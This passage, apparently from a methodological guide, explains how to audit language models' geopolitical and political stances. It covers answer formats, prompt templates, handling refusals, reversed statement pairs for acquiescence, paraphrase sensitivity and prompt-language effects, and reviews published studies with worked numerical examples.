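The standard objection to forced choice comes from Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* They gave ten models the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test. Without an instruction to choose, even the most compliant model picked an option only about three quarters of the time, and several almost never did. They argue that the side a model takes only under pressure is weak evidence about its usual behaviour. When they asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral to take a clear stance in free text, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements and Mistral on 23, and neither switched the other way on any. But free text was unstable too, since small changes to the request produced contradictory answers on 13 statements for GPT-3.5 and 10 for Mistral. They therefore advised auditors to match the test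 to likely use and to limit their claims to the setting tested.

Those models are long out of date, but later studies also find that the form matters. They do not agree on which way it pushes:

- Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, collected mostly free-text answers to 89 statements and found that the Political Compass Test exaggerates the bias of some models.
- *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) found no model significantly out of line with human judgements on a rating scale, but nine of eleven out of line in open answers.
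- *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found the reverse. One model's bias score fell from 16.4% to 1.4% in open answers, mainly because models declined to answer more often.

*GYROval* reviews the wider literature and calls the direction of the effect disputed.

In the most direct recent test, *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) showed models politicians' posts on X. The models judged each post in five multiple-choice questions, replied to it, and quoted it with a comment. For one Gemma model, the researchers kept the 1,460 cases in which at least four of the five multiple-choice answers agreed. The reply expressed the same stance as those answers in 59.8% of cases, and the quote did in 55.4%. So even when the multiple-choice answers were consistent, they predicted poorly what the model would post. Some of the mismatches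 are mild, such as a neutral choice followed by hedged support.

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* shows how an answer format can bring out a response habit that looks like a stance. On the Swiss questionnaire, which has 67 usable questions with four answer options, the mean correlation between how far right a party stands and how much the models agreed with it was -0.77. On the 48 yes-or-no referendums, it was +0.34. Part of the reason is that some models reject nearly everything. Grok voted No on 45 of the 48, including 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones. In a geopolitical audit, a model like that would look pro-Chinese if asked whether to impose sanctions on China and pro-American if asked whether to lift them. But the two Swiss tests also differ in subject matter, so the answer format may not explain the whole gap.

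### Templated and synthetic prompts

Open tasks need thousands of natural requests, which are difficult to write. A *templated* prompt inserts a topic into a fixed sentence, such as "What is your opinion on X?". A language model writes a *synthetic* prompt from scratch, using real users' messages as examples. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, compared 2,700 prompts of each kind on three policy issues and three conflicts. Human judges ranked prompts by how likely a real person was to have typed them. They put synthetic prompts first almost as often as real ones (36% against 39%), and templated ones less often (25%).

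The two kinds produced different stances. On a scale from -2 to +2, where positive scores favour Ukraine, GPT-5.4 mini answered supposedly neutral requests about the war as follows:

| Request | Templated | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Information | +0.79 | +0.06 |
| Opinion | +1.16 | +0.26 |
| Writing | +1.36 | +0.02 |

Chalkidis blames the phrase "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine", which seems to suggest to the model that the invasion was unjustified. The phrase appeared in all 50 templates for each kind of request, so adding more templates would not have averaged out its effect. Across all six topics, scores were on average 0.48 from neutral with neutral templated prompts and 0.07 with synthetic ones. But climate change and Ukraine account for 85% of that difference, and the two methods nearly agreed on several other topics, so careful phrasing might fix many templates. There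 were too few real prompts to measure a stance, so it remains unproven that synthetic prompts give the answers real users get.

The kind of request also affects the score. Among synthetic prompts that asked for a piece of writing, those that took Israel's side scored -1.02 and those that took the Palestinian side scored +1.67. For information requests, the scores were only -0.12 and +0.29. A model that writes a one-sided speech on request is mostly following instructions, so an auditor who wants to measure the model's own stance should use neutral requests.

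### Why more questions of the same form do not help

Suppose the scores in the running example come from agreement ratings. The auditor then asks the same five questions as ordinary requests for an explanation and scores the replies on the same scale:

| Question | Rating | Open answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | +1.8 | +1.0 | 0.8 |
| Chip export controls | +0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| South China Sea | +0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
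| Tariffs | +0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Role of the dollar | -1.0 | -1.0 | 0.0 |
| Mean | +0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

If the auditor increases the number of rating questions to 500 and the spread stays the same, the interval shrinks to between +0.31 and +0.49. That is a precise estimate of how the model answers rating questions, but it excludes zero, the value users would see. The ratings run 0.4 higher on average, and adding more of them doesn't remove that shift. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) lists among the threats to validity that what a model endorses in a questionnaire may not predict what it does in a related task.

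Asking some questions in both forms is much more useful. The five differences have a standard deviation of 0.32, which gives a 95% confidence interval for their mean from +0.01 to +0.79. Five questions are too few to establish which way the model leans, but here they are just enough to show that ratings push its score towards the United States.

There is still a good case for forced choice and ratings when comparing models. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the fixed format "a consistent and tractable basis for large-scale comparison", while conceding that it misses much of what open answers contain. If the format raises every model's score by 0.4, the 0.4 cancels when the auditor subtracts one model's score from another's. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) supports this for factual accuracy. Its comparison of six chatbots came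 out much the same with and without answer options, although the options raised their scores. The case is weaker for stance, because asking for a justification moved DeepSeek and Gemini in opposite directions relative to their scores for American-backed policies, so there was no common shift to cancel. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) uses both multiple-choice and open answers, which seems the best compromise. The auditor can use the fixed format for the large comparison and check a sample of the questions with open answers, the format users see.

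### Recording refusals and neutral answers

The auditor should give a score of 0, meaning neutral, to a reply that sets out both sides evenly. The auditor should leave refusals unscored rather than treat them as neutral, and count them separately, along with replies that reject the question's premise and replies that are off-topic or unreadable.

Neutral answers should stay in the average. Each of Salnikov and colleagues' models gave 42 answers about the United States and China, and some of these took neither side. Scoring the American view as +1 and the Chinese view as -1 gives two possible averages:

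| Model | US view | Chinese view | Both or neither | Average, neutral as 0 | Average, neutral dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34 | 8 | 0 | +0.62 | +0.62 |
| GigaChat | 30 | 6 | 6 | +0.57 | +0.67 |
| Qwen | 13 | 9 | 20 | +0.10 | +0.18 |
| Llama | 12 | 10 | 20 | +0.05 | +0.09 |

Dropping the neutral answers nearly doubles the lean of Qwen and Llama and makes GigaChat, rather than GPT-4o-mini, the most pro-American model. Faulborn and colleagues avoid this by dividing by the total number of agreeing, disagreeing and neutral answers, excluding only unrelated ones. Whether neutral answers are counted matters more for chat models than for base models. Osman and colleagues found that further training raised the share of neutral answers from 3% to 22% for Gemma and from 0% to 11% for Llama.

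No single rule for handling refusals works in every case. Chalkidis excludes them, which does little harm when they make up 2% to 5% of replies. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* sets missing questionnaire answers to the midpoint, after removing models that refuse more than a quarter of the questions. In the referendums, Mistral refused 42% of the Romansh questions and voted Yes on 82% of the rest. Counting the refusals as No would lower the Yes share to about 48%. Refusal rates also depend on the prompt. Gemini refused 98% of the short German referendum questions but only 13% of those that included the full official text.

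Suppose the model in the running example refuses the Taiwan question every time. The average is +0.05 if the auditor drops the question and +0.04 if the refusal counts as zero. Both figures are misleading, because the answer would have been +1.8, which would have raised the average to +0.40. A more honest approach is to calculate the average of the five questions with the missing score set to -2 and then to +2, which gives a range of -0.36 to +0.44. The auditor can report that range next to the average of the questions the model answered.

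Refusals are sometimes evidence of bias. If a model defends one country's conduct but declines to defend the same conduct by its rival, excluding that pair removes the unequal treatment from the results. Abboud and colleagues' score for Qwen3.5-122B falls from 4.96 to 3.56 when pairs containing refusals are excluded, and to 3.27 when pairs containing rejected premises are also excluded. Their lowest-scoring model, GPT-OSS-120B, did well partly because it refused both versions of many scenarios, which is even-handed but not very helpful.

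Overall refusal rates can hide this kind of inequality. In *PowerBench*, they differed by at most 1.7 percentage points between the American and Chinese sides. *PowerBench* found the bias by comparing each request with its swapped version and counting only the pairs where the verdict changed. If 6 requests in 100 change towards refusal and 4 change away from it, the refusal rate rises by only two points, but the changes split 60 to 40. Auditors should report both figures, because the split shows the direction of the bias and the change in the refusal rate shows how often a user would notice it.

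## Testing different wordings and reversed statements

An audit's score can depend on the wording of individual questions and on text that all the questions share. Writing "pledge" instead of "commitment" in the Taiwan statement can change only the score on Taiwan, and such effects average out as the auditor adds questions. The effect of shared text, usually an instruction such as "Do you agree?", does not average out because each added question contains the same text.

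Suppose the auditor in the running example rewrites the five statements, and then separately puts the original statements under a new instruction:

| Question | Original | Statement reworded | Instruction reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | +1.8 | +1.5 | +1.3 |
| Chip export controls | +0.6 | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| South China Sea | +0.4 | -0.1 | 0.0 |
| Tariffs | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Role of the dollar | -1.0 | -0.8 | -1.3 |
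| Mean | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.1 |

Rewording the statements changes individual scores by up to 0.5, but the changes average to zero in this example and would average to roughly zero in a real audit. Their standard deviation is 0.38, so rewording would typically change the mean of five questions by 0.38/√5, or 0.17, and the mean of 500 questions by 0.02. The new instruction lowers every score, by 0.3 on average, and would still lower the mean of 500 questions by about 0.3. The auditor can detect this shift only by trying several instructions.

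Studies often report wording effects in a way that hides whether scores moved in one direction or both. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated tweets from 1 to 5 under two instructions, the second of which also reversed the scale. After the researchers converted the reversed scores back, the two sets differed by 1.05 points on average. That figure ignores the direction of each change, so it would be the same whether every score rose by that amount or half rose and half fell by it. An auditor should also report the average change with its sign.

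To avoid relying on a single wording, Osman and colleagues ask about each of their 4,600 political posts in five ways, based on alignment, favourability, compatibility, agreement and support. Guey and colleagues combine ten opening lines with ten closing lines to make 100 possible instructions. Averaging over these instructions removes much of the effect of any single one, but not the effect of anything they all share, such as the lack of a neutral option.

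### How a reversed pair works

Survey researchers use the term *acquiescence* for a tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. It is a shared wording effect that an auditor can measure and remove. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of about 10% for the size of this effect in human surveys. If every statement in an audit favours the United States, a model that agrees with everything looks pro-American.

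A reversed pair separates the habit from the stance. The auditor writes a statement and its mirror image, and asks about each in a separate conversation. The auditor then codes both answers toward the same country, so that agreeing with the pro-American statement scores above zero and agreeing with the pro-Chinese one scores below zero. Call the two coded scores U and C. Then:

**stance = (U + C) / 2**

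**habit of agreeing = (U - C) / 2**

This works because the stance shifts both coded scores in the same direction, while the habit shifts them in opposite directions. Adding the scores cancels the habit, and subtracting them cancels the stance.

Take two models that both strongly agree that "A outperforms B". The auditor codes toward A:

| | "A outperforms B" | "B outperforms A" | Stance | Habit of agreeing |
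|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | strongly agrees, +2 | strongly disagrees, +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Second model | strongly agrees, +2 | strongly agrees, -2 | 0 | +2 |

With only the first statement, the auditor would give both models the same score. *Geopolitical Bias Probe*, an online tool based on Guey and colleagues' method, runs this test on any comparison a user enters.

In the running example, suppose that all five original statements favour the United States and the five reversed statements average -0.2 when coded toward the United States. The stance is then (0.4 - 0.2)/2 = +0.1, and the habit of agreeing is (0.4 + 0.2)/2 = +0.3, which is three quarters of the apparent lean of +0.4.

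The auditor now has ten statements but still only five questions, and should combine the scores in each pair before calculating a confidence interval. Otherwise the habit of agreeing inflates the spread of the scores. The auditor could instead write half the statements in each direction without pairing them. This cancels the effect of the habit on the overall average if the habit is equally strong in both halves, but each question's score still includes it.

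The method assumes that the habit is equally strong in both directions. If a model agrees more readily with statements that favour China, the auditor would count that difference as stance. The limited range of the scale also distorts the results. A model with a stance of +1.5 and a habit of +1 should score +2.5 and +0.5, but the scale stops at +2, so the auditor would calculate a stance of +1.25 and a habit of +0.75.

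Disagreeing with both statements is also harder to interpret than agreeing with both. Agreeing both that A outperforms B and that B outperforms A is contradictory, but someone who thinks they perform equally well should disagree with both. On a scale without a neutral option, a model's apparent habit of disagreeing may therefore reflect neutrality.

### Eleven models and seven pairs

Guey and colleagues ran their audit in 2025 and again in 2026. Both versions covered the same seven topics with 19,712 prompts, but in 2026 the researchers changed most of the models and rewrote the statement pairs, which are now much better.

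Several of the 2025 pairs were not true opposites. In the pair about the dollar, one statement was that the US is justified in opposing BRICS, a group of emerging economies, to block an alternative currency. The other was that China's efforts to create alternatives benefit the global economy. A person could reject both by believing that the efforts do harm but that the US should not interfere. For such pairs, half the difference between the two answers reflects both a habit of agreeing and real differences in the statements' content.

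For 2026, the researchers wrote each statement as a comparison and reversed it by swapping the two outcomes. One statement is that US tariffs on China would protect economic security more than they would disrupt world trade. The reversed version is that they would disrupt trade more than protect security. The swap also changes which outcome comes first, and the researchers acknowledge that a preference for one order would look like a habit of agreeing.

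Both versions of the test included GPT-4o-mini. Its average on Taiwan hardly changed, from +1.02 to +0.96. Its average on the South China Sea fell from +1.16 to +0.66, and the standard deviation of its answers rose from 0.37 to 1.68. The new statements may not be the only cause, because other parts of the test changed too, but an average from one set of pairs may not hold for another.

The table below shows the 2026 results, averaged over English and Mandarin. The last two columns are calculated from the first two and show the score that an auditor who used only one statement from each pair would have reported.

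| Model | Stance | Habit of agreeing | Only pro-US statements | Only pro-China statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | -1.19 | +0.28 | -0.92 | -1.47 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | -0.74 | -0.25 | -0.99 | -0.49 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | -0.73 | -0.54 | -1.26 | -0.19 |
| Seed 2.0 Lite | -0.72 | +0.13 | -0.60 | -0.85 |
| GLM 5.1 | -0.35 | -0.58 | -0.93 | +0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | -0.29 | -0.69 | -0.98 | +0.41 |
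| Grok 4.3 | -0.07 | +0.02 | -0.06 | -0.09 |
| GPT-5.3-chat | +0.03 | -0.04 | -0.02 | +0.07 |
| Mistral Small | +0.05 | +1.22 | +1.26 | -1.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.41 | -0.16 | +0.25 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.52 | +0.89 | +1.41 | -0.36 |

Mistral, the second model from the worked example, has a stance close to zero. It would have looked strongly pro-American if tested with only pro-American statements, and almost as pro-Chinese as DeepSeek if tested with only pro-Chinese ones. The choice of statement would also have determined which country GLM, Gemini and GPT-4o-mini appeared to favour.

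Guey and colleagues test 11 models and, after correcting for that number, find a lean distinguishable from zero in only four: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Qwen and Seed. All four are Chinese and lean towards China. That test treats the two halves of a pair as separate scores. When the researchers combine the halves first, the probability that a true average of zero would produce a lean as large as GPT-4o-mini's falls from 6% to 2%, before correcting for the number of models. The gap between the American and Chinese models varies by topic, from 0.14 on the dollar to 1.50 on Taiwan.

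The paper's measure of agreement, "swing", is misleading. Mistral and Qwen both have a swing of 0.22, and the paper describes them as equally prone to agree. But the first statement of the pair favours the United States on four topics and China on three, so averaging over topics mostly cancels out a steady habit of agreeing. The habit column above instead uses the paper's average of raw agreement, which equals half the difference within each pair. By that measure, Mistral tends to agree and Qwen tends to disagree. The paper also finds that framing explains only 0.13% of the variation in scores, but this is because the design makes the effects of framing cancel in the same way, so the figure doesn't show that models ignore framing.

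### The word "no", its position and its meaning

A reversed pair of statements can show that a model has a habit, such as answering "no" too often, but not what causes it. The model may favour the word itself, its position in the list of options, or rejecting proposals. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these causes using 20 moral dilemmas and ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families.

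Huang first asked the model whether it approved of an action and, separately, whether it opposed the action, with "yes" printed first in some prompts and "no" first in others. Switching the order reverses a bias towards a place in the order, but not a bias towards a word. However, "yes" always expresses an affirmative verdict in this test, so a bias towards the word can't be distinguished from a bias towards the verdict. Huang therefore replaced the two words with the letters A and B, and varied which verdict each letter stood for and which came first, so that any remaining bias is towards a verdict.

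The causes differ between models. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible pull, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a pull of 0.91 towards "no". The word accounted for 0.70 of this, its position for 0.21, and the verdict for almost nothing. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning seemed nearly free of bias in the yes/no test, at 0.08, but with neutral letters it had a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict. A yes/no test can miss such a pull, perhaps because an opposite pull from the word offsets it. Auditors can still use reversed pairs alone to measure stance, since all three pulls cancel if they are symmetric, but they also need the neutral letters to compare how prone models are to agree.

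The bias was largest on dilemmas where a model was almost undecided. Huang describes this with a formula for the probability that the model endorses an action:

**p = 1 / (1 + e^(-x)), where x = (stance ± pull) / s**

The sign is plus when the model's bias favours endorsing the action and minus when it favours rejecting it. The number s describes how gradually the model moves from rejecting to endorsing as its stance rises. Suppose the pull and s are both 0.2. A model with a stance of zero endorses the action 73% of the time under one phrasing and 27% under the other. With a stance of 0.8, the figures are 99% and 95%. So an audit made up of questions on which a model has firm views will detect almost no tendency to agree, even if the tendency is strong.

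The same thing seems to happen in Guey and colleagues' data. On statements about scientific consensus, most models answered both versions consistently, and Mistral's swing was 0.44. On statements about cultural values, Mistral's swing was about 1.1.

Reasoning before answering reduced some of these pulls and left others in place. Huang got more dependable results by letting the model state its decision in free text and having a second model classify it. The models committed to a clear decision in 97.5% of answers, and judges from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the classifications that both made. The resulting stances also correlated strongly with those from rating scales, typically at 0.87. The study covers moral dilemmas, so the size of each pull may differ for territorial disputes.

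### How far paraphrases move an answer

In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed measurement of wording effects specific to individual questions. They took seven statements from a Swiss voting questionnaire, had GPT-3.5 write 50 paraphrases of each, and measured the probability that a model would answer "yes". One statement was that someone who is not guilty has nothing to fear from state security measures. Llama 3.1 8B leaned towards "no" when the paraphrase used "innocent individuals" and towards "yes" when it used "a person who has not committed any crime".

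They then put 60 other questions, already answered, in front of the statement. In one version the answers came from a Swiss member of parliament, and in another they were random. The table shows the standard deviation across the 50 paraphrases, in percentage points and averaged over the seven statements:

| Model | No examples | Random answers | Real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.3 | 16.5 | 16.2 |
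| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7 | 17.4 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.1 | 19.9 | 11.5 |
| OLMo 7B | 37.4 | 11.6 | 11.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 25.2 | 21.5 | 21.7 |

The examples make every model steadier. In the smaller models, examples with random answers help almost as much as those with real ones, so most of the gain there probably comes from showing the model what an answer looks like. OLMo becomes steady largely by answering "no" to nearly everything.

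This remedy has a serious drawback for a geopolitical audit. With real answers in the prompt, the model has to predict how a particular politician would reply, so the audit no longer measures the stance that an ordinary user meets. Switching between random and real answers also reversed the direction of some models' bias. The averages hide large differences between statements. Without examples, the spread for Llama 405B was 1 point on punishing criminals and 47 on digitalisation, so the result of a pilot with one or two questions could depend heavily on which questions it used.

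### Are stronger models steadier?

Early evidence suggested that they are. In 2024, Ceron, Falk and colleagues, in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, tested six models on 239 policy statements from seven European countries. Each statement had three paraphrases, a negated version and a version with the opposite meaning, and the researchers put them all under six instructions. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance and -1 is perfect reversal:

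| | Paraphrase | Negation | Opposite meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | -0.11 | -0.17 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | -0.30 | -0.25 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | -0.36 | -0.34 |
| Six students | 0.90 | -0.69 | -0.65 |

The largest Llama answered paraphrased statements as consistently as the students did, but it was much worse at reversing its answer when the meaning was reversed. The students weren't perfect either, so an auditor shouldn't expect a model to be. Changing the instruction also changed some answers. Llama 2 7B gave the same answer under all six instructions for only 36% of the statements, compared with 83% for GPT-3.5.

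Several later studies also find that larger models answer more consistently. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) reports that smaller models sometimes switched sides on a motion when the researchers rephrased the prompt, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini rarely did. The overall political pattern persisted across every version. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reviews earlier work and reaches a similar conclusion, but adds that even larger models remain sensitive to paraphrase.

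*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* offers the best comparison on geopolitical issues. It asked nine models about 24 issues, using three wordings for each. Mistral 7B gave at least one opposing answer on 11 issues, while GPT-5 did so only on Kashmir. Reversing the question changed Mistral's stance on eight issues, GPT-5's on two, and GPT-4o's and DeepSeek's on none. These counts include some run-to-run noise because the temperature was 0.9. One reversal is also doubtful because it replaces "Are the Palestinians entitled to their land?" with the same question about the Israelis, and a model can answer yes to both without contradicting itself.

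Haller and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Without examples, the spread grew from 23 points to 30 as the size of the Llama model increased. This may be because larger models give more extreme probabilities, so each changed answer moves the score further. Huang found that neither size nor release date predicted a model's biases. On the whole, newer and larger models seem to switch sides less often when the wording changes, but not reliably enough for an auditor to skip the test.

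The kind of rewording also matters. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) measured how often four families of models gave their most common answer across different versions of a prompt. On opinion questions, the figure was 93% when the researchers swapped in synonyms and 89% when they reworded the instruction. On factual questions, it was 94% for both. The same instruction usually applies to every question, so the effect of its wording may not average out across questions.

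### Writing paraphrases and running a pilot

A paraphrase should change the words and keep the claim. *PoliticsBench* (2026) kept the actors, the stakes and the decision the same in each version of a scenario. For the Taiwan statement, "a formal American pledge to defend Taiwan would steady the Taiwan Strait more than it would unsettle it" is a fair paraphrase. "A US guarantee to fight for Taiwan would deter Chinese aggression" changes the claim, because it strengthens the commitment and assumes who the aggressor is. If such a version changes the score, the model may be responding to the different claim.

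A language model can write the drafts, but people should check them. Ceron and colleagues had native speakers read 60 of their paraphrases and had the students answer the original and altered statements. Having people answer both versions is especially useful for reversed pairs, because a pair is not a true reversal if people who understand the topic often agree with both statements. The auditor should also ask whether someone could sensibly reject both for a reason other than neutrality, as with the 2025 dollar statements. These checks should come before the model being tested answers anything, so that nobody discards a wording because of the score it produced.

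The size of the pilot depends on which wording effect the auditor wants to estimate. With five wordings of one question, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Fifty wordings narrow this to between 0.8 and 1.2 times, but only for that question. Three wordings of each of 20 questions give nearly the same precision with 60 statements, and they cover the question set much better. (These ranges assume roughly bell-shaped effects, so they are only a guide for answers on a short scale.)

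Adding questions doesn't help measure the shared effect, because each instruction provides only one estimate of it. With six instructions, the true value could be about 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate, and with ten, about 0.7 to 1.8 times. A reasonable pilot therefore uses 20 questions, in three wordings each, under ten instructions, for a total of 600 prompts, or 1,200 with the reversed statements. The auditor averages the scores under each instruction and compares the ten averages. If they differ by more than the lean the audit is meant to detect, the main audit should use several instructions and report the range of their results.

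## Setting the prompt language and the implied asker

The prompt's language and any hints about who is asking need different treatment from other choices of wording. Score differences between paraphrases of a question are a nuisance, because users don't choose a paraphrase for its politics. But if the English and Chinese versions get different scores, people in Chicago and Chengdu get different answers, which may be the audit's most important finding.

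Suppose the auditor in the running example also asks the five questions in Chinese:

| Question | English | Chinese | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | +1.8 | +0.6 | 1.2 |
| Chip export controls | +0.6 | -0.2 | 0.8 |
| South China Sea | +0.4 | -0.6 | 1.0 |
| Tariffs | +0.2 | -0.4 | 0.6 |
| Role of the dollar | -1.0 | -1.4 | 0.4 |
| Mean | +0.4 | -0.4 | 0.8 |

The model's answers to these questions favour the United States in English and China in Chinese, but its average score over both languages is exactly zero. An auditor who reported only the average would call the model neutral.

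The difference between languages is also easier to establish than the model's lean in either one. The 95% confidence intervals for the English mean (-0.84 to +1.64) and the Chinese mean (-1.30 to +0.50) both include zero. The differences vary much less from question to question, and the interval for their mean is +0.41 to +1.19. Five questions are enough here to show that the prompt language affects the model's stance, but not which side the model favours in either language.

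Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, distinguish *model bias*, a slant that comes from training, from *inference bias*, a slant that comes from the language of the question. They tested models in four languages. Answers to factual questions tended to follow the language of the question, while both training and language affected answers about East Asian disputes.

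### Sixty issues in English and Chinese

Lim and Röttger ran the most detailed test of prompt language on US and Chinese issues. They collected 6,382 US news articles about China and 6,992 Chinese news articles about the United States. They grouped the articles by subject and picked 30 issues from each set, such as Tibet and TikTok's ownership from the US articles, and gun violence and US policy on Taiwan from the Chinese articles.

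Combining the 60 issues with 100 writing requests, such as a letter to one's boss about the issue, in three framings and two languages gives 36,000 prompts per model. Two American models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3, answered each prompt once at temperature zero. Another model labelled each answer either as a refusal or on a five-step scale from "only pro" to "only con".

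On issues about China, the share of "only pro" answers rose in every model when the prompt was in Chinese. It went from 10.9% to 30.2% for DeepSeek, from 6.3% to 29.5% for Qwen, from 6.0% to 22.1% for GPT-4o-mini and from 7.0% to 16.7% for Llama. The table below converts all the published shares into averages, from +2 for "only pro" to -2 for "only con", leaving out refusals:

| Model | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese |
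|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | -0.28 | +0.31 | +0.19 | +0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 | -0.42 | -0.09 | +0.07 | +0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | -0.18 | +0.52 | -0.07 | -0.12 |
| Qwen 3 | -0.15 | +0.59 | -0.08 | -0.14 |

GPT-4o-mini is a real case of the problem in the running example. Its average scores on China issues in the two languages almost cancel, so an audit that pooled the languages would find no slant.

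Lim and Röttger conclude that Chinese prompts favour China and disfavour the United States. The averages support the claim about China better than the claim about the United States. GPT-4o-mini and Llama also wrote more favourably about US issues when the prompt was in Chinese, so some of the shift may be a general tendency to write more positively in that language. GPT-4o-mini's average rose by 0.59 on China issues and by 0.17 on US issues, so 0.42 of the rise is specific to China. The US averages for DeepSeek and Qwen fell slightly, so general positivity can't explain their shift.

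An auditor who wants a single scale from China to the United States first has to decide which country a favourable essay on each issue supports. These averages don't account for that. The US group, for example, includes the strengthening of ties between China and Russia in opposition to the United States, and a favourable essay on that subject is not pro-American.

### Language against the developer's country

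To compare the effect of language with that of the developer's country, Lim and Röttger used the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. It is zero when two sets of answers contain the same mix of labels, and it grows as the mixes differ. The mean was 0.0663 between languages and 0.0559 between US and Chinese models. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but it is small next to the variation between issues, where the standard deviations are 0.07 and 0.09. The results for single issues are more informative:

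| Issue | Divergence by language | Divergence by developer's country |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese foreign influence campaigns | 0.348 | 0.104 |
| China's handling of COVID-19 | 0.229 | 0.021 |
| China's push for technological self-reliance | 0.211 | 0.010 |
| Treatment of Uyghurs | 0.172 | 0.467 |
| China's control over Tibet | 0.167 | 0.414 |
| US policy on Taiwan | 0.091 | 0.099 |
| US influence in Latin America | 0.021 | 0.096 |

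According to the paper's summary, sovereignty and human rights are among the subjects on which language matters most. But in its figures for Tibet and the Uyghurs, the developer's country mattered more than twice as much as language. Language was the dominant factor on subjects such as COVID-19 and technology. Auditors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the importance of language, depending on whether they asked only about Tibet and Xinjiang or only about China's pandemic policy.

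Refusal rates also depended on the prompt language. Across the four models, 3% of requests in English about Chinese foreign surveillance were refused, compared with 19% of requests in Chinese. For Chinese cyber-espionage, the rates were 2% in English and 14% in Chinese. An average that leaves out refusals therefore gives these subjects less weight in Chinese than in English.

### Other languages and other disputes

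In research reported by Fortune (2026), four models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered the same political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. With no language effect, the figure would be about 50%. These percentages measure how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, not how much more, so a model could reach 88% through many tiny differences. In a second test covering 37 countries, the same models tended to describe countries with less press freedom more favourably in those countries' main languages.

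Chupilkin's *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* covers far more languages. Three current models rated 20 statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages, ten times each. The score is the average agreement with pro-Russian statements minus the average agreement with pro-Ukrainian ones, from -100 to +100. It was -70 in Ukrainian, -54 in Swedish, -45 in Russian and -43 in Mandarin. The models favoured Ukraine in every language, so an average over languages would show which side they favoured but hide the 25-point gap between Ukrainian and Russian.

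Public opinion of Russia tended to be better in countries whose languages produced scores closer to Russia's side (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries). Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda in many languages may have entered the training data, but doesn't trace it there. Poor model performance in some languages could explain part of the pattern. A model that handles a language poorly may give similar ratings to both sides, which moves the score towards zero and looks like a shift towards Russia. The score closest to zero, -27, was in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic with little text online. This explanation doesn't apply to Russian or Mandarin, which the models handle well.

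An audit can also miss an effect of language when a model scores at the bottom of the scale in both languages. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* tested 17 models on Taiwan's sovereignty, and Qwen3 Max scored 0 out of 10 in both Chinese and English. A finer scale might have shown a difference. Several Western models in the same study did worse in Chinese than in English.

### Checking the translation

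Translating a question changes its wording as well as its language, so a difference in scores could come from either. Lim and Röttger translated their 100 writing requests by hand and checked each for equivalent meaning. But every prompt about an issue includes the issue's name, so even a slight slant in the name affects all of them. They translated "Xi Jinping's approach to governance" with the phrase *zhiguo zhi dao*, roughly "the way of governing a state", which has a classical and faintly admiring tone. On this issue GPT-4o-mini wrote mostly neutral texts in English and mostly supportive ones in Chinese, and the phrase may account for some of that shift.

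Some terms have no neutral equivalent in another language. Vietnamese speakers call the South China Sea the East Sea, and a literal translation of the English name would sound odd to them and might suggest a Chinese point of view. The auditor has to choose between translating such terms literally and using the usual local term, and should state which they chose.

*Extending Beacon to Hindi* (2026), a study of how models give in to users, compares an English original with a literal Hindi translation and a Hindi version adapted to Indian culture. The gap between the English and the literal Hindi mainly reflects the language, and the gap between the two Hindi versions reflects the adaptation. In a geopolitical audit that uses this design, the literal version should usually be the main one, because adapting a question can easily change the dispute it is about.

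A sound check has three steps:

1. One person translates the questions, and another, who has not seen the originals, translates them back. The auditor compares the result with the originals.
2. People fluent in both languages say whether either version favours a side.
3. A second translator makes an independent translation, and the model answers both.

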